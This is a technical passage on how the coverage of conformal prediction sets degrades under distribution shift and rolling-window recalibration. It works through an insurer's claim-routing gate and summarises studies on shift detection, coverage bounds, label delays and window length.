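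Saeed and colleagues measured how well such tests work on simulated streams of decisions. Each stream began with 200 cases like the training tasks. In the next 200, a quarter, half or all of the cases came from a shifted environment. They ran 50 streams for each combination of environment and severity. One test used a chi-squared statistic to compare the frequencies of predicted labels in the latest 50 cases with the usual frequencies.

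In some streams, the later cases included news articles whose most common topic outnumbered the rarest by 10 or 100 to one. Each article still looked ordinary, and only the topic proportions had changed. When all the later cases came from this skewed mix, the predicted-label test raised an alarm in 95 percent of streams with the smaller Qwen3 model and 99 percent with the larger, after about 36 cases. When half of them did, it raised an alarm in 80 and 86 percent. Tests on the model's confidence, or on each input's distance from a reference pool, raised an alarm in at most 1 percent.

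When the subject matter changed, the distance test raised an alarm in 97 and 98 percent of streams within about a dozen cases. A test on entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities, caught the change in only 33 and 6 percent. A team that monitors only average uncertainty could therefore miss a complete change of topic.

The predicted-label test also raised false alarms in 6 and 10 percent of unshifted streams, although Saeed and colleagues had set it to allow at most 5 percent. An alarm does not imply a loss of accuracy. The smaller model was more accurate on the unbalanced news articles than on its usual mix of tasks, because news topics are easier than the other tasks.

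### A change of mix with nothing else changed

Suppose the insurer receives claims by web form, email and phone photo. The gate covers 98 percent of web claims, 95 percent of email claims and 80 percent of photo claims. At calibration, the three channels made up 60, 30 and 10 percent of claims. A new phone app then changes the shares to 40, 30 and 30 percent.

Coverage before = 0.60 × 98 + 0.30 × 95 + 0.10 × 80 = 95.3 percent.

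Coverage now = 0.40 × 98 + 0.30 × 95 + 0.30 × 80 = 91.7 percent.

Coverage has dropped by 3.6 points, although the gate does exactly as well in each channel as it did before. It was always poor on photos, but there used to be too few photos to lower the average much.

This change is easy to see without labels. A window of 50 claims used to contain about 30 web claims, 15 emails and 5 photos, and now contains about 20, 15 and 15. Comparing counts like these with the old mix gives a chi-squared statistic of 23, well above the usual cutoff of 6. If the insurer knows the coverage for each channel, it can also calculate the new overall coverage.

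The insurer's real records will be less tidy, because coverage within the channels will move as well. Its calibration set and audit might divide up like this:

| Channel | Covered at calibration | Covered in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Web form | 294 of 300 (98.0%) | 132 of 135 (97.8%) |
| Email | 142 of 150 (94.7%) | 85 of 90 (94.4%) |
| Phone photo | 40 of 50 (80.0%) | 57 of 75 (76.0%) |
| All | 476 of 500 (95.2%) | 274 of 300 (91.3%) |

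The drop of 3.9 points splits exactly into a part due to mix and a part within the channels:

coverage lost = sum of (old share − new share) × average coverage + sum of average share × (old coverage − new coverage),

where each average is halfway between the old and new values for that channel.

- Mix: 0.15 × 97.9 for web, nothing for email and −0.15 × 78.0 for photos, which makes 3.0 points.
- Within channels: 0.525 × 0.2 + 0.30 × 0.2 + 0.175 × 4.0, which makes 0.9 points.

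The averages are a convention. The mix part would be 2.7 points using only the old coverages and 3.3 points using only the new ones.

The insurer knows the mix part more precisely than the part within channels. It can count channels in all its traffic, so the shares are nearly exact, and the mix part has a margin of about 1.1 points either way. The part within channels depends on small numbers of labelled photos, so its margin is about 3.5 points. The growth in photos is therefore enough to explain most of the gap, but photos may also have become harder.

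The split also depends on how the cases are grouped. If customers now send more blurred photos, the table shows a loss within the photo channel, but a table that separated blurred from sharp photos would show it as another change of mix. A loss within a group therefore does not prove that the relation between inputs and correct categories has changed.

The same arithmetic works when the groups are the true categories. The insurer cannot count these directly, but it can estimate their shares from the predicted categories if the shift is purely a label shift. Suppose the model's first choice is "storm" for 90 percent of true storm claims and 2 percent of all others, and the share of claims it calls "storm" rises from 10.8 to 28.4 percent. The correction formula for judges gives (0.284 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02) = 0.30, so true storm claims have risen from 10 to 30 percent of traffic. If the gate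 covers 80 percent of storm claims and 97 percent of the rest, total coverage has fallen from 95.3 to 91.9 percent. This forecast needs no new labels, but it is wrong if storm claims now look different.

### Measuring coverage by group

Average coverage can look good even when the gate fails on most cases in some groups. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, calibrated image classifiers on one style of picture and tested them on another, with a 90 percent target. For a shift from clip art to realistic images, average coverage was 98.1 percent, but coverage in the worst of 65 classes was 19.2 percent. For a shift from sketches to realistic images, the average was 97.2 percent and the worst of 345 classes had 45.6 percent. These figures are averages over ten repetitions, so chance would not explain a class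 falling from 90 to 19 percent.

A small audit has the opposite problem of making sound groups look faulty. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) examines several common measures, and one of the most common is the average absolute difference between each group's coverage and the target. If true coverage were exactly 95 percent in all twelve of the insurer's categories, this measure would still average 3.5 points with 25 audited claims per category, and 1.1 points with 250.

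The measure also weights every group equally. A category with 5 audited claims and one miss has a difference of 15 points, which adds 1.25 points to an average over twelve categories. Weighting each category by its number of claims reduces that to 0.25 points. Another measure is the lowest coverage found by searching through slices of the data. Braun and colleagues warn that with too little data this search isolates the misses and exaggerates the problem.

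They propose to treat the question as a prediction task. If coverage is 95 percent for every kind of claim, nothing known about a claim on arrival can help to predict whether the gate will miss it. The insurer can test this on its audit sample:

1. For each audited claim, record whether the gate covered it, along with its channel, broker, length and predicted category.
2. Divide the claims into five parts. Train a classifier on four of them to predict whether the gate covers a claim, apply it to the fifth, and rotate until every claim has a prediction.
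3. Give each claim a 1 if the gate covered it and a 0 if not. If the classifier puts the claim's chance of coverage above 95 percent, subtract 0.95 from that number. If it puts the chance below, subtract the number from 0.95.
4. Average the results.

If true coverage is 95 percent everywhere, the average should be close to zero whatever the classifier predicts. Otherwise, it estimates how far coverage is from 95 percent for a typical claim, and tends to be too low if the classifier is poor. For the insurer, a classifier that learned to separate photos from web claims would give an average of about 6 points, with a standard error of 1.6. An even shortfall across all claims would give 3.7 points, so only the excess over 3.7 is evidence that coverage is lower for some claims than for others. An average near 3.7 could mean that the shortfall is even, or that 300 labels were too few for the classifier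 to learn anything.

A group that stands out needs its own confidence interval. For the 75 photo claims, the exact 95 percent interval for coverage runs from about 65 to 85 percent. This clearly excludes 95 percent coverage but includes the 80 percent that photos had at calibration.

### A limit on how much coverage a shift can cost

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a limit on the coverage gap that assumes nothing about the data:

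coverage gap ≤ (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

The left-hand side is the nominal coverage minus the probability that the gate covers the next claim. On the right, n is the number of calibration claims. The weight wᵢ, fixed in advance between 0 and 1, determines how much claim i counts in setting the threshold. An ordinary gate gives every claim a weight of 1. The extra 1 in the denominator stands for the new claim, as it does in the rank formula.

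The distance dᵢ measures how much swapping the new claim with calibration claim i changes the probability distribution of the full sequence of 501 claims. It is the total variation distance between the distributions before and after the swap, which is the largest difference between them in the probability of any event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If the claims are exchangeable, every distance is 0 and the ordinary guarantee holds.

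With equal weights, the limit is therefore roughly the average distance between the old claims and the new one. If the claims are independent, dᵢ is at most 2t − t², where t is the distance between the distributions of claim i and the new claim.

In the example of pure mix change, t is 0.20, because photos rose from 10 to 30 percent of claims and no other difference is larger. The limit is (500/501) × (0.40 − 0.04), or 35.9 points, about ten times the actual loss of 3.6 points. The limit exceeds the loss partly because the swap disturbs two places in the sequence. For a single jump from one distribution to another, coverage cannot fall by more than 20 points, because no event can change in probability by more than t. The rest of the gap comes from allowing for the worst case, in which the gate covered all the claims that disappeared and misses all those that replaced them.

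More importantly, nobody knows t for real claims. It depends on the inputs and correct categories jointly, and a few hundred labelled documents are far too few to estimate it. It can also be large for trivial reasons. If every web form now has a new logo, no new image is identical to an old one, so t is 1 for that channel and the limit rules out almost nothing, even if logos don't affect the model's output.

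Barber and colleagues also prove a sharper version in which the distances compare only the scores, ignoring details that do not affect them. But these are the scores of the right answers, so the insurer needs fresh labels to compute them, and with fresh labels it can measure coverage directly.

The limit also doesn't give the direction of the change. Barber and colleagues point out that mild violations of exchangeability can raise or lower coverage, and that nobody can predict which without further assumptions. The result is more useful for explaining why small shifts do little harm, and for choosing weights when a team repairs a gate.

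One of their experiments used a control to isolate the effect of time. They predicted electricity transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years, with a coverage target of 90 percent. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2 percent of the readings in their original order and 89.9 percent after a random shuffle. The data and method were the same, so the loss came from the order of the readings.

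### How much coverage fell in practice

The most systematic evidence comes from engineering. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods for producing 95 percent intervals on seven engineering datasets, with three grades of shift. The mildest grade was a random split, so training and test cases were exchangeable. In the "soft" grade, the test cases were skewed towards one end of a physical variable, such as temperature, but still overlapped the training cases. In the "hard" grade, they lay beyond the training range or came from a new regime, such as an engine fault absent from the training data.

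| Conformal method | Random split | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst group | Hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals of fixed width | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% |
| Width learned from the data | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% |
| Width that grows away from the training data | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% |

The figures are averages over the seven datasets. With a random split, every conformal method covered at least 94.6 percent on every dataset, so a team that tested only on random splits would have had no warning of the shortfall. Under hard shift, the 11 methods that always gave an answer averaged between 40 and 75 percent coverage. The best of them reached 75 percent, but its intervals averaged two thirds of the target's full range, which is too wide to be of much use.

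Models can fail on cases outside their training range. In one dataset for predicting the heating load of buildings, the test buildings had more glazing than any in training. Tree-based models repeat their outermost prediction for anything beyond the training range, so two of them predicted an average of 22.8 units when the true average was 25.4. Coverage for the tree-based methods was between 2 and 4 percent.

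Coverage averaged 46 percent across the 11 methods on the five datasets where the test cases lay outside the training range, and 81 percent on the two where mainly the relation between inputs and answers had changed. The smaller loss is harder to notice. One of these two datasets came from an air-quality sensor calibrated before December and used through the winter. At most 1.6 percent of the winter readings lay outside the earlier range on any single input, so an alarm for out-of-range values would rarely have gone off. Yet monthly coverage for the method with learned widths was between 86 and 93 percent from December to March.

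The inputs had changed in some way. A classifier trained to tell old readings from new ones separated them so well that the calibration data were equivalent to only 33 comparable cases, compared with 579 under a random split. A test on combinations of inputs would probably have detected the change but could not have measured the loss.

Lawal and colleagues also describe a fault that looks like a shift. When they drew calibration rows at random, the same engines appeared in both training and calibration, and coverage of new engines fell from 96 to 90 percent for fixed-width intervals, even though the new engines were of the same kind. Similarly, an insurer whose training and calibration claims come from the same brokers could see poor coverage for every new broker, even though the kind of claim had not changed.

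#### A change of population

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* applied kidney-disease models to a new population, and coverage fell below 25 percent against a target of 90 percent. The models were built on data from 400 patients at a hospital in India, 62.5 percent of whom had the disease. The new population was a demonstration dataset of 97 patients from Boston, 23.7 percent of whom had it. The Boston records lacked seven of the 24 inputs, so the study filled them in with typical values from the Indian patients.

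The lower frequency of disease explains very little of this. The random forest had covered 59 of 61 test patients. Even if both misses were among the 23 healthy patients, the change in mix alone would have lowered coverage only to about 93 percent, but it fell to 20.6 percent. Almost all of the loss therefore occurred within the healthy and diseased groups, and the filled-in values are an obvious possible cause.

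Logistic regression appears to have predicted disease for every patient. Its prediction sets each contained exactly one answer, and they covered 23.7 percent of patients, which is exactly the share who had the disease. If it did predict disease for everyone, counting the predicted labels would have exposed the fault before any diagnosis arrived. The study calls the comparison a stress test, and with 97 patients and missing inputs, it is weak evidence of how much coverage would be lost between two hospitals with complete records.

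#### The same shift with different losses

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, compared eight classification tasks from one supply chain as COVID-19 disrupted it. The models trained on data from before February 2020, calibration used half of the data from February to July, and the test used everything later. The target was 90 percent coverage. Averaged over 50 training runs, coverage fell by 0.1 points on one task, by 8 to 19 points on four, and by more than 70 points on three. The largest drop was 77.1 points. The smallest calibration set had over 35,000 records, so chance in the calibration draw did not cause the losses.

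Lee then applied three standard measures of shift: maximum mean discrepancy (a distance between samples), a classifier trained to distinguish old records from new ones, and the population stability index used in credit scoring. All three detected a shift in all eight tasks, but none had a rank correlation above 0.19 with the drop in coverage.

Eight tasks are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, and the measures could not vary much across them. The classifier could tell old records from new more than 99.9 percent of the time on every task. Five of the tasks also appear to use the same sales records, in which case their inputs shifted in much the same way. This lack of variation also reflects a general weakness of such measures, which describe only the data, when the loss depends on how a particular model uses it.

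Lee got a better result by measuring how much of each model's total feature importance belonged to its most important input. This share had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the drop across the eight tasks, and 0.85 across 16 tasks in nine domains. In two of the worst cases, the most important input was a sales document number, and new documents have new numbers. The measure worked for gradient-boosted models but poorly for random forests and neural networks, so it would not transfer directly to the insurer's language model. The insurer can still ask whether its model relies on something that will be different next year, such as a policy number or a form layout.

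In the tasks with the largest losses, the models became more confident and the prediction sets shrank. In a gate like the insurer's, more claims would then have a single category, and fewer would go to handlers. On a dashboard that shows only the acceptance rate, this would look like an improvement.

### When unlabelled data are enough

Suppose 4 percent of the insurer's claims are photos of wet ceilings taken after a storm, and the gate returns only "water damage" for them. Coverage is 95 percent if the old rules still apply, because that label is then correct, but 91 percent if the insurer's new rules class these claims as storm damage. The photos, probabilities and prediction sets are identical either way, so a million more unlabelled claims would not show which coverage figure is correct.

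Han and colleagues prove a general version of this. When the shift can take any form, two different relations between inputs and correct answers can fit the same labelled old data and unlabelled new data. Without new labels, a gate that must cover every class under both relations has to return larger sets than necessary under one of them.

The proof does not apply when something ties the new cases to the old ones. Input monitoring can be enough if the insurer's rules and labelling practice have not changed, the calibration set contained plenty of claims like those now arriving, and only the shares of known groups have changed. The insurer can then calculate the new coverage from the new shares, as it did for the three channels. It has to justify the first condition with evidence from outside the data, for example by asking the people who write the rules.

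Fresh labels are necessary if the rules have changed, if a new kind of claim has no counterpart in the calibration set, or if coverage has fallen while the inputs and predicted categories look unchanged. An alarm on the inputs still helps in these cases by showing which claims to label first.

The price depends on how much the insurer wants to know. Han and colleagues give a procedure that uses fresh labels to set a separate threshold for each class, with a stated confidence that all of them reach the target. It can set a finite threshold for a class only if the number of labels m in that class satisfies

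(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ / (2K),

where α is the permitted miss rate, K the number of classes, and δ the permitted chance that any class falls short. For the insurer's twelve categories, 95 percent coverage and 95 percent confidence, m is 121 per category, or 1,452 labels in all. A category with fewer has to appear in every prediction set. Those numbers only make a finite threshold possible, and halving the error in the thresholds takes about four times as many labels. Rare categories add to the cost if the insurer labels claims at random. If one makes up 1 percent of traffic, it takes about 12,100 claims to find 121 examples.

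Checking one suspicious group takes far fewer labels. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 60 percent in the coverage of photo claims, the insurer needs about 80 labelled photos from each period. To detect the fall from 80 to 76 percent that its audit suggested, it would need about 1,700 from each.

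## Test the rolling window

The insurer's threshold has stayed at 0.88 since calibration. Other teams recompute theirs every day or week from the most recent labelled cases, so that the threshold adjusts as the cases change. This rolling window can itself cause a coverage gap, even when the model is sound and the labels are correct.

A gate often has two rolling windows. The system sets its threshold from the scores in the first, so that window's length affects which cases the system acts on. The second holds the hits and misses that the dashboard averages, and its length affects only the chart. If one setting controls both, a team that lengthens it to smooth a jumpy chart also makes the threshold slower to react. Wang and Girolimetto (2026), in *conformalForecast*, warn against confusing the score history with a third window, the data used to fit the model.

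### Too few scores, or the wrong rank

A 95 percent threshold needs at least 19 scores. If the insurer computes each category's threshold from that category's latest ten claims, the correct threshold is infinite, so every prediction set includes that category. Code that uses the largest of the ten scores instead keeps the threshold finite but lowers average coverage to 10/11, or 90.9 percent.

A second error is leaving out the "+ 1" correction in the rank formula, which reduces coverage more in a short rolling window than it would with the insurer's 500 scores.

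| Scores in window | Method | Rank used | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Largest score substituted | 10 | 90.9% |
| 20 | Without the correction | 19 | 90.5% |
| 20 | Correct | 20 | 95.2% |
| 60 | Without the correction | 57 | 93.4% |
| 60 | Correct | 58 | 95.1% |

With 22 scores, the uncorrected rank is 21 and average coverage is 21/23, or 91.3 percent, the same figure the insurer's audit found. Library functions can cause a similar loss of coverage. NumPy's default quantile function interpolates between neighbouring scores, and with 60 scores it returns a value just above the 57th.

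This error may explain a shortfall in published results. *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* (Halkiewicz, 2026) leaves out the correction. Its tests on three financial series used windows of 17 scores and a 90 percent target. The uncorrected rank is 16, which gives coverage of 16/18, or 88.9 percent, under exchangeability. Measured coverage was 88.3, 88.9 and 89.0 percent. The corrected rank, 17, would have given 94.4 percent, since no rank in a window of 17 scores gives coverage between those two levels.

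*Temporal Conformal Prediction (TCP)* (Aich, Aich and Jain, 2025) handles both problems correctly. Its code takes the 58th of 60 scores and rejects any rank larger than the number of scores in the window. The insurer can test its own code by passing it the numbers 1 to 60 as scores, which should give a threshold of 58.

### Noise that averages out

With 60 independent scores and the correct rank, a threshold's true coverage follows a Beta(58, 3) distribution. The standard deviation is 2.7 points, compared with 1.0 for the insurer's 500 calibration claims. About one in 19 thresholds set from 60 scores covers less than 90 percent.

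Under exchangeability, this noise does not lower the long-run average. Each new claim has a 58/61 chance of being covered by a threshold set from the 60 claims in the window, and weeks with a low threshold offset weeks with a high one. But if a fixed threshold happens to give low coverage, coverage stays low until someone replaces it.

Calibration noise affects how to read an audit. If all 300 audited claims came under a single threshold based on 60 scores, the measured rate would have a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points, so 91.3 percent would be only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. If the audit instead covered twelve weeks, with a separate set of 60 scores behind each week's threshold, most of the calibration noise would average out. The standard deviation would fall to 1.5 points, and 91.3 percent would be 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. A short window is therefore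 unlikely to explain a gap that persists through many refreshes.

### Old scores and late labels

If the cases keep getting harder, the older scores in the window will keep understating current errors, and coverage will stay below the nominal level. The loss is easiest to calculate when the answer is a number. Suppose the insurer has another gate that estimates repair costs and puts an interval around each estimate, with the absolute error as the score. If the errors are normally distributed, a 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either way. If the standard deviation of errors in the window was 10 percent smaller than it is now, the interval extends only 1.76 current standard deviations, and coverage is 92.2 percent. If it was 12.6 percent smaller, coverage is 91.3 percent.

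Late labels make the data in the window older than the window's length suggests. Suppose errors from a week ago are 1 percent smaller than today's, those from two weeks ago 2 percent smaller, and so on. A window of the latest 12 weeks has an average age of 6 weeks, and coverage is about 93.5 percent. If labels take 6 weeks to arrive, the average age doubles and coverage falls to about 91.6 percent.

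Whether a delay matters depends on how long the conditions last. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, compare the two through a delay-to-memory ratio, r = τ/L. Here τ is the delay and L is the time over which the relevant correlation falls to about 37 percent of its starting value. In the simplest case, each period's error is correlated with the previous one by a factor φ, and

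L = −1/ln φ, so the correlation left after the delay is e⁻ʳ.

Suppose the difficulty of the insurer's claims has a week-to-week correlation of 0.8, which makes L 4.5 weeks. With a two-week delay, r is 0.45 and a correlation of 0.64 remains. With a 12-week delay, r is 2.7 and the correlation falls to 0.07, so the newest labelled claims carry almost no information about this week's temporary conditions. At that delay, shortening the window would add noise without helping the threshold follow temporary changes, though it could still help with a lasting trend.

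El Halabi and Brandt tested the ratio in simulations of a method that adjusts the threshold online. The ratio largely accounted for the method's performance when the errors themselves were correlated, but less so when only their size persisted or when the process switched between regimes. The insurer should therefore use it as a rough check.

Old scores can also make a threshold too high. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) reports a simulation in which very short windows moved coverage away from the target, while very long ones tended to give wider, more conservative intervals. If the insurer's claims have become easier since last winter, winter scores in the window raise coverage, and too much work goes to handlers.

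### Windows that lose their misses

Suppose handlers label a claim by choosing from the gate's shortlist. If the right category is missing, they sort the claim outside the system, and its score never enters the window. A dashboard that reads the same log would therefore show no misses. The first threshold covers 95 percent of claims. The next covers 95 percent of those covered claims, or 90.3 percent of all claims (0.95²). After another refresh, coverage falls to 85.7 percent (0.95³). These figures assume a large window that refills completely between refreshes, with no other change in the claims.

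If some misses do enter, the decline stops at a lower level. Let k be the chance that a miss enters the window, divided by the chance that a covered case does. Coverage settles where misses make up 5 percent of the window, which gives

long-run coverage = 0.95k / (0.05 + 0.95k).

Realised coverage is 95 percent when k = 1 and 91.3 percent when k = 0.55, so losing 45 percent of the misses is enough to produce the insurer's audit figure.

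Late labels can cause the same distortion in either direction. In the earlier example of quick complaints, the insurer had labels after two weeks for 80 percent of misses but only 44 percent of covered claims. A window of these labels has a k of about 1.8, so coverage would settle near 97 percent. If labels for misses arrived more slowly than labels for covered claims, coverage would settle below the target.

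*Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) studies systems that learn the right answer only when it is in the prediction set. Its experiments cover image classification, document retrieval and setting reserve prices in auctions, with a 90 percent coverage target and 10,000 cases per run. Two baselines fell short of the target on all three tasks, including one that updated its score distribution only when it saw the right answer.

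The paper's own method met the target by recording every miss as if its score equalled the current threshold. The threshold starts high enough to keep every answer in the set, then falls as evidence accumulates and never rises again. While the threshold is above its ideal value, every miss must also score above that value, so the exact score does not matter.

The method needs a safety margin to keep the threshold from falling too far. By its formula, this margin makes a run of 10,000 cases keep every answer for about the first 920 cases at a 90 percent target, and for about the first 3,700 at 95 percent. The proof also assumes independent cases from an unchanging source. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) addresses the harder problem of data that violate this assumption.

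If a gate's coverage has already fallen to 91.3 percent, recording misses at the threshold would stop the decline but not reverse it. No recorded score could exceed the current threshold, so the next threshold could not be higher. To restore coverage, the insurer would have to find the correct categories of the missing claims and compute their real scores.

### Cases that resemble each other

Among the insurer's 500 calibration claims, clusters of similar claims made coverage more variable. In a short window, clusters can also lower average coverage. If 60 claims come from ten storms, with six identical scores per storm, the 58th smallest score is the largest of ten distinct values. Using that score as the threshold covers a claim from a new storm 90.9 percent of the time on average, the same as if the window held ten scores and the code had substituted the largest.

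Usually the resemblance is weaker and fades with time. If the correlation between two claims' outcomes is 0.5 for neighbours and halves with each further claim between them, the variance of the measured miss rate is about three times as large as for independent claims. The 60 claims are then equivalent to about 20 independent ones, and the standard deviation of a threshold's coverage rises from 2.7 to about 4.8 points.

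*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) measures what happens when a calibration ignores such dependence. Its monitor checks a language-model agent that schedules machine maintenance. The monitor compares each new estimate of an engine's remaining life with recent estimates that passed the same check, and sends the new estimate to a person if it is implausible. Each estimate uses 30 operating cycles of sensor data, and consecutive estimates share 29 of them.

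A monitor with a rolling window of five estimates was meant to escalate 5 percent of normal cases. On 100 test engines from a NASA benchmark, it escalated 14.0 percent when calibration treated every estimate as a separate case. For one engine in ten, it escalated about a third of the estimates or more. Calibrating on whole engine histories instead lowered the overall rate to 3.4 percent.

Overlap alone probably does not explain the excess. A memoryless version of the monitor, also calibrated case by case, escalated 5.8 percent. Arunkumar and colleagues point to the rule that keeps rejected estimates out of the memory. After one rejection, the monitor compares later estimates with older ones and may reject the later ones too. With a memory of 30 estimates, the monitor calibrated case by case escalated only 2.7 percent.

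Calibrating on whole histories for a 5 percent target requires at least 19 histories, regardless of how many estimates each contains. An insurer would likewise need to count storms rather than individual claims if claims from the same storm behaved almost alike.

### How long should the window be?

A longer window has less noise but older scores. Halkiewicz analyses this trade-off for forecasts of a time series, using the latest m forecast errors out of a history of length T. The resulting limit on the coverage error has four terms:

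coverage error ≤ Γ/√m + approximation error + L × m/T + forecasting error.

- The first term is the noise in a threshold based on m scores. Γ is at least 0.5 and grows with the dependence between scores.
- The second is the error of a linear approximation used in the proof, which shrinks faster than the first term as m grows.
- The third is staleness. L limits how far the distribution of scores can move over the whole history.
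- The fourth is the difference between the actual forecasts and ideal ones, and does not depend on the window.

Only the first and third terms matter for choosing m. Their sum is smallest at

m = (ΓT / 2L)^(2/3),

so the best window grows in proportion to T^(2/3). A history eight times as long calls for a window four times as long.

With T = 1,000, Γ = 0.5 and L = 0.25, the best window has 100 scores, and the two terms are 5.0 and 2.5 points, which sum to 7.5. Halving the window raises the sum to 8.3 points and doubling it raises the sum to 8.5, so an approximate choice is good enough. Even with the best window, the limit of 7.5 points is too loose to diagnose a gap of 3.7 points.

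The first term is the likely error in a single threshold, and these errors partly cancel over many refreshes. The third term does not cancel while the scores move in one direction. A team concerned only with long-run coverage can therefore use a shorter window than this rule suggests, but a team that needs coverage near the target every week needs the full window.

Halkiewicz also presents a proof that no procedure can achieve a smaller coverage error across all such series. This cannot hold for average coverage alone, because a gate that keeps every possible answer in a random 95 percent of cases, and none in the rest, has exactly 95 percent coverage whatever the data. Ge and colleagues mention this trick as a reason to look at more than coverage.

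The rule assumes that scores change gradually, that dependence between them fades with time, and that scores near the threshold are neither extremely sparse nor extremely concentrated. Changing the prompt or claims rules overnight violates the first assumption. The exponent of 2/3 also requires scores to change roughly in proportion to elapsed time.

Halkiewicz tested rolling windows on six series from economics, finance and electricity, with a 90 percent coverage target. A rolling window beat the full history in 31 of 36 comparisons on a score that penalises both wide intervals and misses, with a median improvement of 12.3 percent in those 31. Coverage was within 2 percentage points of the target for every series when forecasting one or five steps ahead. It was less reliable at 22 steps, where coverage for unemployment was 81 to 82 percent.

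The rule for the window's length did less well. The best window ranged from 0.05 to 4.6 times T^(2/3):

| Series | T^(2/3) | Best window tested |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 returns | 338 | 17 |
| Unemployment | 64 | 212 |
| Electricity load | 377 | 1,748 |

For the S&P 500, 17 was the shortest window tested, so the best one may be shorter. Rapid changes in volatility are a more likely reason for these short financial windows than strong dependence between scores, which is the reason Halkiewicz gives. By the formula above, stronger dependence increases Γ and calls for a longer window.

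Across 93 series from the M4 forecasting competition, the best window grew roughly as T^0.61 after controlling for how often each series was recorded. The 95 percent interval for the exponent, 0.42 to 0.81, includes the predicted 2/3 but also 1/2. The search only considered windows within fixed multiples of T^(2/3), which favours the predicted exponent. The insurer can start with T^(2/3) but should also try much shorter and much longer windows.

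Another option is to choose the window length from the data at each refresh. *SPACE* (2026) starts with a short window and extends it backwards in blocks. It stops when a test shows that either the new block or the whole window differs from the most recent scores. This can exclude claims from before a sudden change, but a test based on a few recent scores will miss small differences.

### The window behind the dashboard

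The dashboard can hide a bad period even when the threshold window is correct. Aich and colleagues forecast intervals for 13 financial series, including share indices, cryptocurrencies, commodities and exchange rates. At each of 1,448 dates from January 2019 to May 2025, they fitted a model to 192 past returns and computed a threshold from the next 60. The target coverage was 95 percent.

For the S&P 500, coverage over all dates was 95.23 percent. From February to April 2020, as COVID-19 spread, it was 80 percent. That period had 55 observations and 11 of the 69 misses, whereas a method with 95 percent coverage would have missed about 3. Coverage on the remaining dates was 95.8 percent, which is why the overall figure looks right.

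Stale scores are a plausible cause, since all 60 came from calmer months when the crisis began. A model that directly tracks volatility covered 94.6 percent of S&P 500 returns in the same period. But on gold, that model covered 70.9 percent, while the rolling threshold covered 87.3 percent. With 55 observations per series, these results don't establish which method is better in a crisis, but they do show that a six-year average can hide large shortfalls in coverage during one.

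The dashboard's window determines how much of such a fall is visible. Average coverage over 250 returns that included the whole crisis would have been about 92 percent. The insurer's audit average is similarly ambiguous. If its 300 claims came in equal numbers from 12 weeks, coverage would average 91.3 percent whether it held steady at that level or was 95 percent for eight weeks and 84 percent for four. Weekly figures could separate the two cases only roughly, because with 25 audited claims a week, even a gate exactly on target has an 80 percent chance of at least one week at 88 percent or lower over the 12 weeks.

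El Halabi and Brandt report the largest deviation from the target over any stretch of 100 or 250 consecutive cases. A team should compare this figure with what chance alone would produce, as it should with the lowest coverage among twelve categories.

A long dashboard window is also slow to show a repair. If the insurer fixes the gate today, a 12-week average will include faulty weeks for almost three more months, and longer if labels are late. The average will rise as each faulty week drops out, even though the gate has not changed again. The dashboard should therefore mark the date of every threshold change and show coverage separately before and after it.

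Monitoring can still be valid when labels arrive late. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves that one monitoring method's guarantee holds when the delays are independent of the outcomes. The delays still slow the detection of problems.

### Replay past weeks with different windows

Replaying past data can show which of these effects the insurer's window has. Unlike the earlier replay of calibration claims, this replay keeps the system the same and changes only the window.

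1. Collect past claims with their filing dates, the dates their labels arrived, and their right categories. Include the misses.
2. Score all of them with the current system, leaving out any that it trained on.
3. For each past week, compute the threshold that the live code would have set. Use only claims whose labels had arrived by then, as Wang and Girolimetto require.
4. Apply that threshold to the claims filed in that week, and record hits and misses.
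5. Repeat with other window lengths and label delays, always measuring coverage on the same claims.

The last condition is easy to break because a longer window takes longer to fill. When Aich and colleagues varied their window, the number of evaluated dates ranged from 1,200 to 1,600, and they note that their comparison cannot isolate the effect of window length. The insurer should start every run on the date the longest window is full.

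For the repair-cost gate, suppose 20 labelled claims arrive each week and errors grow by 1 percent a week, as before. With the correct rank and independent errors, average coverage would be about:

| Window | Standard deviation of one threshold's coverage, without drift | Labels at once | After 6 weeks | After 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 claims (3 weeks) | 2.7 points | 94.8% | 93.2% | 91.3% |
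| 240 claims (12 weeks) | 1.4 | 93.5% | 91.7% | 89.4% |
| 480 claims (24 weeks) | 1.0 | 91.8% | 89.5% | 86.7% |

The shortest window has the best average coverage in every column but the least stable thresholds. With a 12-week delay, even that window reaches only 91.3 percent, so the insurer would gain more from faster labels than from changing the window length. Paying staff to label a random sample of new claims each week would shorten the delay. The insurer would then use those claims to set the threshold, so the audit would need a separate sample.

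The insurer should also run the replay with the claims in random order and no label delay. Shuffling removes the trend and the resemblance between neighbouring claims, so coverage should return to the value expected from the rank, which is 95.1 percent for 60 scores. If it is near 93.4 percent instead, the code probably omits the "+ 1".

To test for self-selection, the insurer can compare a replay that uses every label with one that uses only the labels the live window received. This works only if the history includes the correct categories for the misses that the live window lost. If it doesn't, both replays will look equally good, and the insurer will first have to label a random sample of old claims.

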